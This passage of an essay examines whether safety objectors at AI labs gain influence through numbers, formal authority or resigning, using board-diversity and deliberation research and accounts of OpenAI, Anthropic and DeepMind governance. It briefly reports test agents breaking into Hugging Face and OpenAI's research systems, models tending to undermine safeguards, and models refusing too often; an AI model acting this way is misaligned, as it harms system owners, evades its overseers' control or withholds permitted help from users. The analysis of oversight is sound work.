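According to Kramer and colleagues, "the magic seems to occur" when a third woman joins a board. Three women disagree with each other often enough that nobody can take one of them to speak for all. The board starts to treat them as individuals, and the kind of questions they ask becomes normal. Asch found that a second dissenter helps the first to hold out, but the Kramer interviews suggest that the majority doesn't change how it listens until there is a third.

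The interviews are good evidence of what serving on these boards was like, but weak evidence that the third woman caused the change. Most of the interviewees were women directors, and the chief executives interviewed included only nine men, according to the Wellesley Centers for Women, which hosted the project. Boards that appointed three women may also have been more willing to listen before any of them arrived. Such boards were unusual in 2005, when only 76 of the 500 largest companies had three or more women directors.

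*Does Critical Mass Matter?* reports more limited support for the theory from 46 interviews with directors and other insiders. Some of the women said that having more women on the board made them more comfortable, but that doesn't show that it changed the board's decisions. In *Seen and not heard*, Tilbury and Sealy (2024) asked whether having at least three women removes the barriers to women's participation in the boardroom. Their subtitle refers to "process loss beyond critical mass", meaning that a board can pass the supposed threshold and still fail to use what its members have to offer.

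### Innovation and profit

Torchia, Calabrò and Huse (2011), in *Women Directors on Corporate Boards*, looked for the same threshold in 317 Norwegian companies. They compared boards with no women, one, two, and three or more, and found that companies with at least three were more innovative. The board's work on strategy accounted for the link. But as Joecks and colleagues note, the companies reported their own level of innovation, and people who are proud of a modern board may also describe their company as innovative. The data come from 2005 and 2006, so they can't show whether the women directors or the innovation came first.

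Joecks and colleagues used a more objective measure, return on equity, which is a company's profit as a percentage of its shareholders' capital. They followed 151 listed German companies from 2000 to 2005 and sorted their supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee the managers, into Kanter's four types. Each observation in the table is one company in one year.

| Type of board | Share of women | Observations | Average return on equity |
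|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 394 | 9.6% |
| Skewed | Under 20% | 360 | 7.7% |
| Tilted | 20% to under 40% | 79 | 12.3% |
| Balanced | 40% or more | 5 | 12.4% |

Companies with skewed boards did worse than those with all-male boards, and those with tilted boards did better than those with skewed ones. There were too few balanced boards to support much of a conclusion. Joecks and colleagues considered Kanter's cut-offs rather arbitrary, so they fitted a curve to the data to find the critical mass. On that curve, performance falls until a board has about 10 per cent women, then rises, and passes the level of an all-male board at about 30 per cent, which is about three women on an average board of 11 or 12 people.

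But a U-shaped curve has no jump or sudden change in slope. The 30 per cent is the point where companies have made up the earlier loss. Joecks and colleagues also call the figure "rather tentative", since the curve didn't hold up with other measures of performance or a different set of controls. In a simpler comparison, return on equity was about five percentage points higher with three or more women than with one, and this advantage did hold up with other measures of performance. Having two women rather than one made no significant difference.

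Joecks and colleagues measured each board's make-up a year before the company's profits, and checked for signs that good results were attracting women. This makes it less likely that profit explains the number of women, but another factor could still explain both. A change forced from outside the companies would be better evidence. In Norway, a 2003 law required public companies to fill 40 per cent of their board seats with women by 2008. Ahern and Dittmar studied 248 Norwegian companies and found that having more women on the board was associated with lower market value relative to assets. The new directors also tended to be younger and to have less experience as chief executives, so the fall in value may have had little to do with the number of women. Still, the expected benefit didn't appear, even though women's share of board seats rose well past 30 per cent.

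The evidence looks better for social responsibility. *Board gender diversity and corporate social responsibility* reviews 92 studies that used company records, and finds that companies whose boards have at least three women generally do better on social performance and reporting. This held in countries with compulsory quotas and in those with voluntary ones. The review can't establish that the women caused the difference, though, because companies that care about their social reputation have reasons both to appoint women and to improve their social performance and reporting.

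That outcome is more relevant than profit for a safety objector, who is asking the lab to give up revenue to avoid harming other people. A rise in return on equity wouldn't show that anyone had listened to her. However, none of these designs isolates the effect of adding a third objector to a group.

### Boards that stop at two

If a minority needs three members to have influence, many companies stop one short when appointing women to their boards. Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity Thresholds*, studied the boards of 1,441 large American companies in 2013, when the average board had 1.36 women. They simulated randomly reassigning the existing directors 10,000 times, keeping every board the same size, to see how women would be distributed if companies ignored gender. The number of boards with exactly two women was 12 per cent higher than in the simulations. Among companies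 in the S&P 500, an index of the largest and best known, it was 45 per cent higher.

Chang and colleagues think that companies look at how many women other boards have and stop adding women once they can no longer be singled out. The history fits this explanation. In 2002 and 2003, when boards averaged fewer than one woman, more boards than expected had exactly one. From 2005, when the average was above one, more boards than expected had two. The excess was larger among companies that the media mentioned more often.

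They then looked at 9,989 appointments between 2004 and 2013. Once a board had two women, the chance that its next director would be a woman dropped by about four percentage points beyond the general trend, and by about nine points in the S&P 500. Only 16.5 per cent of all new directors were women, so these are large drops.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these analyses show only correlations, so they also ran an experiment. They asked 479 people to choose a new director for an imaginary board from three qualified candidates, one of them a woman. When the board already had one woman, 50 per cent chose the female candidate, but when it had two, only 36 per cent did. The researchers had assigned the boards at random, so the number of women must have caused this difference. However, the test for a sudden drop at two narrowly missed statistical significance, and the participants were people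 paid 25 cents to take an online survey, not directors.

The experiment measured how people choose members of a group, not how much influence those members have once they join. Selection still matters for the critical-mass view, which depends on a lab hiring enough people to reach the threshold. If journalists and politicians check whether a lab has a safety team, the lab may expand the team until it looks like its rivals' teams and then stop. Looking responsible could easily take fewer safety staff than changing a launch.

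### When the minority grows

Kanter expected a minority's position to improve as it grew. The sociologist Hubert Blalock had predicted the opposite in 1967. In his theory of race relations, a growing minority threatens the majority, which responds with more discrimination. In *The effects of group proportions on group dynamics*, Tolbert, Andrews and Simons describe this as a dispute between theories of contact, in which people get on better as they see more of each other, and theories of competition, in which they compete more for jobs and status.

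Zimmer found several workplaces that fit Blalock's prediction. Anne Harlan and Carol Weiss studied women managers in two companies, and the women reported more opposition from male colleagues where the sex ratio was less skewed. In a comparison of two steel companies, men had more negative attitudes towards women at the company that employed more of them. In the car industry, sexual harassment became more frequent and more severe as the numbers of women and men became more equal. But Cynthia Epstein found that women in law school attracted less attention and opposition as their numbers rose over 20 years. Two companies are a small sample, and attitudes may differ between them for many reasons, but these cases at least show that higher numbers don't reliably reduce hostility.

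Hewstone and colleagues cite work suggesting that the discrimination keeps growing until the minority reaches about 30 to 40 per cent. In the invented lab, 100 objectors might therefore get a worse reception than 10. Ten people who want to fix the logs are a minor nuisance, but a hundred who want more of the computing budget and a say over release dates threaten other people's plans, and at 10 per cent of the staff they are still easy to outvote.

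A lab's managers can also respond by hiring fewer people who seem likely to object, which the men in the steel company perhaps could not do. Shlegeris's ten employees avoid this by asking for little, which seems hard for 100 people to do.

### Critical acts and critical actors

Politicians and campaigners have often claimed that women change a parliament once they hold about 30 per cent of the seats. The Danish political scientist Drude Dahlerup examined this idea in 1988 in *From a Small to a Large Minority*, when women had reached roughly that share in most Scandinavian parliaments. Politics there had changed in several ways, but Dahlerup couldn't attribute the changes to the number of women because the rest of society had changed too. She also objected to the "critical mass" metaphor, which comes from nuclear physics, because a chain reaction starts by itself once there is enough uranium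 in one place, while politicians have to decide to act.

Dahlerup suggested looking instead for critical acts, which considerably change the minority's position and lead to further changes. For example, a woman might reach a senior position and recruit other women, or a party might adopt a quota. A larger minority may find such acts easier but never try them, and a small minority can sometimes manage one.

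In *Analysing Women's Substantive Representation* (2009), Sarah Childs and Mona Lena Krook recommended studying critical actors, who put forward proposals themselves or encourage others to act, regardless of how many women are in the legislature. Some critical actors are men. Researchers would then ask who makes a difference and how, instead of when women make a difference.

In a lab, a critical act might be getting the test for tampering written into the release procedure, so that the next objector doesn't need allies in the meeting. Another would be getting onto the hiring panel. The critical actor could even be a product manager who isn't especially worried about AI but is tired of launches that go wrong. This idea is closer to the presence view than to critical mass, except that the outcome depends on what the few people do. It also helps explain why the same number of objectors could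 achieve a lot at one lab and nothing at another.

The weakness of the critical-actor idea is that it is easy to apply after the fact. Once a policy has passed, someone must have pushed for it, and we can call that person a critical actor. A fair test would pick out the likely actors in advance and include those who pushed just as hard and failed. The numbers theory at least makes a prediction that could be wrong.

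### Counting people by what they think

Nearly all of this evidence is about women, and safety staff differ from the women Kanter observed. They are often well paid, and the lab hired them for their expertise. If low status causes most of the harm, they should suffer less from being few. But a well-paid safety researcher can still have low status. Her team may get the least computing power, and colleagues who call her a "doomer" stigmatize her opinion.

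A safety dissenter can keep her opinion to herself, so adding dissenters works differently from adding women to a board, where everyone can see the change on the day a third woman joins. A third doubter in a launch meeting changes nothing for the other two until they find out that she agrees with them.

Kramer and colleagues thought that three women broke the stereotype because they disagreed with each other. But three people who object to a release agree on at least that point, and their colleagues may hear the same objection three times. To get the benefit that the directors described, they would probably have to differ visibly on something else. For example, one might object because of the logs and another because of the security of the model's weights (the numbers that a thief would need to copy it), while the third might have supported the previous two releases.

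Finally, objectors can be a majority in their own team and still be too few in the group that decides on a launch. Suppose 60 of the lab's 100 objectors make up its safety team. In their own meetings they are the dominant group, and a visiting product manager is the token. If no one from that team sits in the launch group and the other 40 objectors are scattered at random among the remaining staff, a launch group of ten has less than a 1 per cent chance of including at least three of them. With the same 100 objectors all scattered at random, the chance was about 7 per cent.

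The safety team would probably send a reviewer to that meeting. Her colleagues there will treat her as the representative of a group, which is her job. She has advantages over the lone sceptic, since she brings the work of 60 people and can't easily be dismissed as an eccentric. But the launch team can discount her objection as what the safety team always says. It would be harder to discount an objection from one of its own engineers, so a single ally on the launch team may help her more than another ten colleagues in safety.

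## The case that authority matters more than numbers

An engineer on the launch team who shares the safety team's doubts can raise them and still be overruled. If the launch requires her signature, she can block it by refusing to sign. People who think authority matters most expect this power to matter more than how many colleagues agree with her.

In the invented lab, the voting rule could make a very large difference. Suppose ten randomly chosen employees out of 1,000 vote on the launch and nobody changes their mind. Under majority rule, objectors need six votes to stop the release. Even with 300 objectors in the company, they would have six or more only about 5 per cent of the time. If the model ships only when all ten agree, one objector is enough, so even 10 objectors in the whole company would stop the launch about 10 per cent of the time.

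This calculation assumes that people vote as they privately think and that the rule affects only how the group counts votes, but in practice the rule also affects who talks.

### Majority rule and unanimity

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. A roll of dice determined whether a group would decide by majority or unanimously. Before earning money by correcting spelling errors, each group had to choose the fairest way to share it, from letting everyone keep their own earnings to splitting the total equally. Members talked for about 25 minutes on average, then voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and measured their share of the talking. An equal share would be 20 per cent.

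| Women in the group | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17.9% | 20.5% | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| Two | 17.6% | 21.6% | 16.6% | 22.2% |
| Three | 17.3% | 24.0% | 16.3% | 25.5% |
| Four | 17.8% | 28.9% | 20.4% | 18.3% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60 per cent as much as the average man in her group. Under unanimity she spoke 87 per cent as much, and the remaining gap could be chance. Larger numbers helped women under majority rule, but women reached an equal share only when a group had four of them. Karpowitz and colleagues had expected three women to do better. They suggest that women may need a very large majority to overcome their disadvantage, or that the result for three was noise. Noise is plausible because each figure comes from only six to ten groups.

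After the discussion, each person privately named the most influential member of the group. When women were outnumbered, a woman came first in 25 per cent of groups under unanimity and 13 per cent under majority rule. No lone woman came first under majority rule. When women were the majority, they did better under majority rule, with a woman coming first in 73 per cent of groups, compared with 53 per cent under unanimity. Speaking time explained more than half of the combined effect of rule and numbers on influence. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant add that when women were few and the majority decided, the interruptions they received were negative on balance. The women then lost influence in other people's eyes and in their own.

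The explanation is partly about votes. Under majority rule, three members of a five-person group can decide without listening to the other two, so each extra ally is valuable until a faction has three. Under unanimity, the three need everyone's agreement, and an outnumbered member knows it. Karpowitz and colleagues think the rule also affects what people regard as good behaviour. A group that needs unanimity expects everyone to take part, while a group that decides by majority accepts that there will be a contest and someone will lose.

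A unanimity rule helps whoever is outnumbered, whether or not they need help. Under unanimity, a lone man among four women did 28.9 per cent of the talking, the largest share in the table. In a lab, requiring everyone to agree before a launch would help a lone objector, but requiring everyone to agree before a delay would help a lone enthusiast, even if nine colleagues had doubts.

The case for extending this finding from women to people with unpopular opinions is stronger than it was for the boardroom studies. Earlier researchers had already found that a unanimity rule protects minorities of opinion, and Karpowitz and colleagues were testing whether it would protect women too. In mock juries, for instance, people changed their views more during discussion when the verdict had to be unanimous. But a unanimity rule can also pressure the minority to go along in the end. Karpowitz and colleagues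 measured who spoke and who seemed influential, and deliberately did not examine whose preferred principle won.

The participants were also strangers with equal votes and no boss present, but at a lab, an executive usually decides on a launch after hearing recommendations. The nearest equivalent to unanimity there is requiring a second signature from someone whose career doesn't depend on the first signer.

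### Risk officers and shuttle engineers

Banks have employed people to object to profitable risks for much longer than AI labs have. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk management was. They didn't count risk staff. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its best-paid people and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee had experienced members and met often.

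Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better performance during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores also tended to have lower risk the following year. A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid bad loans, so the officer's rank may not be what lowered the risk. Still, the result fits the authority view better than the presence view, because a bank could employ a risk officer and score badly. Someone could score AI labs similarly, by checking whether the head of safety is one of the five best-paid executives.

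The report on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia takes the case for independence further. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch. NASA engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that year that the engineers had had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

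NASA had plenty of safety staff, but their funding came from the programme they were supposed to check. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would set the engineering standards and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

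This was an expert diagnosis of one disaster, and nobody can test whether a different organisation would have prevented it. But it identifies a factor that vote-counting misses, which is who has the power to stop a launch. The engineer in the invented lab has to persuade people who will be blamed if the model is late. An authority of the kind the board wanted would not be blamed for that, and a launch with faulty logs would need its permission, so the launch would be delayed if neither side could prove its case within six weeks.

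### Who can stop a model

At OpenAI, the body closest to launch decisions is the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, the group reviews test results and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and makes all final decisions. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

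The group has more power at earlier stages than at the launch itself. It approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause a disaster and decides whether the policy covers a model when that is unclear. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations about a model's capabilities, though OpenAI can limit this when the information is very sensitive. An objector on another team could use that summary to find out whether the reviewers shared her concern.

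The Safety and Security Committee has a much clearer right to say no. It can demand safeguards, and can even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. Its present powers come from the terms on which Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out. The committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds the models. When those directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

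Fortune (2025) points out that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and California's attorney general are the only people named in the state's long agreement with OpenAI. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he may observe. The two boards otherwise have the same members, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. The committee is therefore formally independent of the chief executive, but nearly everyone on the board it answers to also helps direct the company.

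The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally requested delays to models twice. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. This is the clearest public evidence that a body with formal authority over safety has changed launch dates at an AI lab. The evidence would be stronger if we knew which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A committee might meet no pushback because everyone accepts its authority, or because it asks only for what management is already willing to give.

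All the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any dedicated staff to help them. This would matter a great deal in Aghion and Tirole's model, where an uninformed superior has to rely on a subordinate's proposal. If the committee independently learned the facts about 5 per cent of launches, and the company knew them for 90 per cent, the company's proposal would settle 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent, of launches, even though the committee would have the same legal power over all of them.

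The committee depends on staff inside the company for its facts, and the press and OpenAI disagree about how the company now organises those staff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that responsibility for particular risks had gone to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin worries that no single team would then have an overview of all the risks. A part-time committee would find it hard to assemble that overview itself.

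Anthropic has given one employee more authority over the decision. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive both had to approve training and release decisions. They then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Although the officer had this authority, he was employed by the company whose plans he was judging. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took on the role in 2024.

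Anthropic described the Trust in 2023 as a group of people with no financial stake in the company who would, in time, elect a majority of its directors. The board picked the first trustees, and trustees choose their own successors. The Trust can't stop a release itself, but it could replace directors who refuse to. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. This matters more if the company sells shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed its prospectus by late October 2026.

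Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to judge from outside. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, corporate bodies would review and approve a response plan when a model came close to a dangerous capability. The framework listed DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google as examples, but didn't specify who appoints their members or who can overrule them. DeepMind belongs to Google, so an objector who persuaded every council at DeepMind might still need Google's executives to agree.

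### The board that could not make its decision stick

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the legal right to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company, and a law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI found that they had acted within their discretion. But within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman. Altman was back in less than a week, and three of the four left the board.

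Altman's removal was not a straightforward act of safety dissent. The directors announced that he had not been consistently candid with them, and gave the staff no examples. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said the following year that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By then the employees had long since sided with Altman, whom they knew, because the directors wouldn't explain their decision.

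Why staff chose Altman is still disputed. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* discusses a letter in which the company presented their support for him as commitment to its mission. Former staff disagreed, pointing to financial incentives and distrust inside the company. If staff mainly wanted an explanation, a future board with a documented safety case might keep their support. But if they were mainly protecting the value of their shares, even a well-explained decision could provoke another revolt if it cost the company a lot of money.

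Either way, the directors' power depended on whether people would work under their decision. This is some evidence that numbers matter, but the case was rather extreme. About nine in ten employees threatened to leave at once, and they had jobs waiting elsewhere. If 300 people in the invented lab signed a letter against a launch but had no other jobs waiting, they would have much less leverage.

The crisis is also a poor guide to smaller decisions. Removing a popular chief executive threatened the whole company, while a delayed model release is an ordinary annoyance in the software business. That may be why Kolter's committee could get two delays without open conflict. A board can have enough support to postpone a launch but not enough to replace the chief executive. That would become a serious problem if the chief executive ignored a request for a delay.

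### What OpenAI held back in August 2026

A rule written in advance might avoid some of this, because nobody has to confront the chief executive when the decision comes up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains such a rule for the three kinds of dangerous ability it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

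On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that an upcoming model, Astra, was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the resulting slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI was slowing other work at about the same time because agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in. Two later OpenAI announcements, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), make it possible to tell the pauses apart. Several of them concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results.

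| What OpenAI held back | Main reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running in research clusters with the ability to execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | The July incident | OpenAI reviewed the work case by case and let some of it resume |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The July incident | Resumed after two weeks |
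| Astra work that did not meet new security controls | The possible Critical rating | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The need for stronger safeguards and evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |

Only the third pause follows directly from the Critical rule. OpenAI continued some development of Astra but stopped the activities that fell short of its new controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise states that the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company, and that work without them had to wait. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety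 overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first announcement.

None of these announcements names the person or body that ordered the pauses. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designated deputy would have made the final decision after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The announcements mention neither that group's recommendation nor any order from the Safety and Security Committee. We can't tell whether a safety body insisted on the pauses or the executives wanted them anyway. The executives had reasons of their own, since the agents in July had also broken into OpenAI's research systems.

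Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on how one reads it. OpenAI could argue that it specified the necessary controls as soon as it saw the test results, so only work that fell short of the new standard had to stop. Not For Private Gain argues that the framework was supposed to be updated before any model reached the Critical level, and that the company improvised its controls instead. The order matters because by the time OpenAI wrote the standard, it already had the model and could work out what each control would cost.

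Even so, the rule probably made the safety staff's job easier. OpenAI had defined the Critical level more than a year earlier, so in August they didn't have to persuade anyone that such an ability would be serious. Nor did they have to prove that Astra had it, because the company acted when it could not rule it out, which is close to the burden of proof that the Columbia board wanted. OpenAI reported great expense and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity.

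The same framework would give less help to the engineer with the faulty logs. It classifies a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards as only a "research category". The company must show that its safeguards hold up despite such tampering only if the model has also reached a High or Critical level in one of the three tracked abilities. If her model falls below those levels, she still has to persuade her manager.

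Some of the new authority went to people well below the executives. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. In June, by contrast, staff who had linked suspicious activity to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack advised that the test did not have to be stopped. The new rule lets a few people stop an activity without winning a vote or finding allies, because they don't have to prove that anything is wrong. But it applies to running models and doesn't give anyone on those teams a veto over a launch.

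### Rules that the company can rewrite

A rule helps an objector only as long as the company keeps it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards. Axios reports that the company "dialed back that language" in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticism Mowshowitz reproduces, went further, saying that the third version of the policy abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk.

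Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that Anthropic improves the whole industry by showing that a lab can build AI responsibly, and that this works much better when the company is at the frontier. A lab that stopped alone would lose that influence, and its rivals would carry on. He also listed voluntary sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting California's SB 53 and putting strict biological safeguards on its models.

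The argument has some force, since a promise to stop alone may do little good if competitors don't stop, and openly withdrawing a promise may be better than breaking it later. But a commitment to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company will find the case for flexibility most convincing. The change also weakened objectors inside Anthropic without altering their number or anyone's rank. In January an employee could have told an executive that the company had promised to stop in a given situation, but by March she would have had to argue that stopping was wise.

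The bodies meant to protect the policy couldn't easily prevent this. Under the 2025 version, the board approved changes after consulting the Trust, so the directors who could hold the company to its commitment could also release it from that commitment. OpenAI's framework also says the company may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

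Commercial pressure can also loosen safeguards without changing a written commitment. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic reduced some safeguards on its newest models after customers complained about refusals. Medical and biology questions would trigger 85 per cent fewer interventions. Many of the old interventions were presumably mistakes, so the change may not have made the models more dangerous. But an employee who thought the cut went too far would have had to argue against paying customers shortly before the company tried to go public.

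California can penalise a large developer that breaks the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, which gives labs a reason to promise less in that document. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate framework for SB 53. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves out the duty to stop development at the Critical level and largely concerns models released outside the company. Calvin similarly objects that Anthropic's version has no binding provisions on internal use. The rule behind the Astra pause is therefore in the document that OpenAI can change with less legal risk.

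OpenAI's legal department manages changes to the legally enforceable framework. The Safety and Security Committee sees important changes "for oversight", and OpenAI has to publish these with reasons within 30 days. A safety researcher would at least find out that a rule had changed, though perhaps only afterward.

The committee's own powers are harder to remove, because OpenAI agreed them with two attorneys general. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. This protection depends on the states enforcing it. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who, like Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Ten months into that year, it had not named one. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee would keep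 its right to halt a release after the sale.

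## The case for leaving, and what departures achieved

An employee who has watched her company weaken a safety rule may decide that she can do more by resigning than by arguing. Some people think she should never have taken the job. Joe Rogero's *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025) advises software engineers to turn down every job at companies like OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) gives much the same advice to people who want to do only safety work at a lab.

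### The argument against taking the job

Rogero and Ellen both think that a lab changes the people who join it more than they change the lab. Rogero argues that to steer a lab from inside, a newcomer would have to reach an influential position, keep her own views on the way up, push the company against its financial incentives and survive the backlash. Rogero thinks safety-minded people have already tried this and lost. Ellen adds that managers can move safety researchers to work they never agreed to do, and that long hours among equally well-paid colleagues make it harder for them to judge the company.

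Labs can also use her research for other purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helps models do what people want, and it also made chatbots much easier to sell.

Ellen uses the term "safety-washing" for what she thinks labs gain by looking serious about safety: a reputation that helps them recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. A safety team could provide these benefits without affecting any decisions. Ellen also blames 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, for listing lab jobs on its website. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours disagreed, and that even a job outside safety could be the best step for some readers.

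People who defend these jobs often say that an insider could sound the alarm in an emergency. Rogero doubts that a newcomer would know about the emergency, because labs are likely to keep their most sensitive information for senior researchers. The insider could also sound the alarm only once, since the lab would probably keep her away from sensitive work afterwards even if the law stopped it from firing her. This gives her a reason to wait for better proof, perhaps until it is too late. The engineer who found the faulty logs might well save her one warning for something worse.

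The claim that labs absorb their critics is hard to test, because an insider who had been absorbed might still say that she thinks for herself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, gave the claim some support in an interview with Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. He said that the majority's opinion and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside a company, so staff naturally conclude that humanity will benefit if their own company wins the race. But he didn't regret joining. He thought he had learned useful things and probably made a positive difference, and he only wished he had left sooner. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* also counts it as an advantage that insiders can see the politics and bureaucracy behind a model. This evidence fits advice to leave in time better than advice never to join.

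### Researchers the labs can't easily replace

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary that a venture capitalist wrote around the start of Donald Trump's second term, gives insiders much more credit. An AI technologist once told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, but very few people could extend what the best models do, and some of them earned $5 million a year or more. A lab can't quickly train replacements for such people, so its executives have to care what they think. The commentary's examples include employees who resisted military contracts and the OpenAI staff whose threat to leave brought back their chief executive in 2023.

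That is an argument for being able to leave, but an employee who actually leaves can no longer threaten to. The commentary also accepts that a single employee may be unable to stop a release, since leaders control the budgets and one training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It therefore recommends that researchers organise, for instance to elect a representative to the company's board.

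The scarce researchers and the worried ones may also be different people. The commentary is mostly about researchers who can make models more capable. If the invented lab's 60 safety staff threatened to resign over the logs, the executive might expect the launch to go ahead without them, perhaps more smoothly. Five engineers who run the training cluster could worry her more, but only if they cared enough about the logs to risk their jobs.

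Other labs make the threat more credible by competing for the same people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group of researchers who move between companies for pay, computing power and influence over what the company builds. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), researchers also consider whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly. A lab with a reputation for ignoring warnings could therefore have trouble hiring. But when people change labs all the time, one more resignation attracts little notice and usually gives a competitor the skills the first lab lost.

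Researchers may not keep this power for long. Some told Axios that the time in which their expertise would command a premium was running short, because AI might eventually do more of the work of improving AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. If an agent's hour were worth as much as an employee's, employees would supply one-seventh of the total, and losing a tenth of the staff would reduce that total by about 1.4 per cent.

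But agent hours and human hours are not equally valuable, because agents need people to direct and check them. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If employees' agents stopped when they left, the company would still lose a tenth of its output when it lost a tenth of its staff. For now, automation may be moving leverage from junior staff to people whose judgement the company trusts. Anthropic was filling a smaller share of its technical positions with juniors, and its hiring managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgement.

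### Who gets the job next

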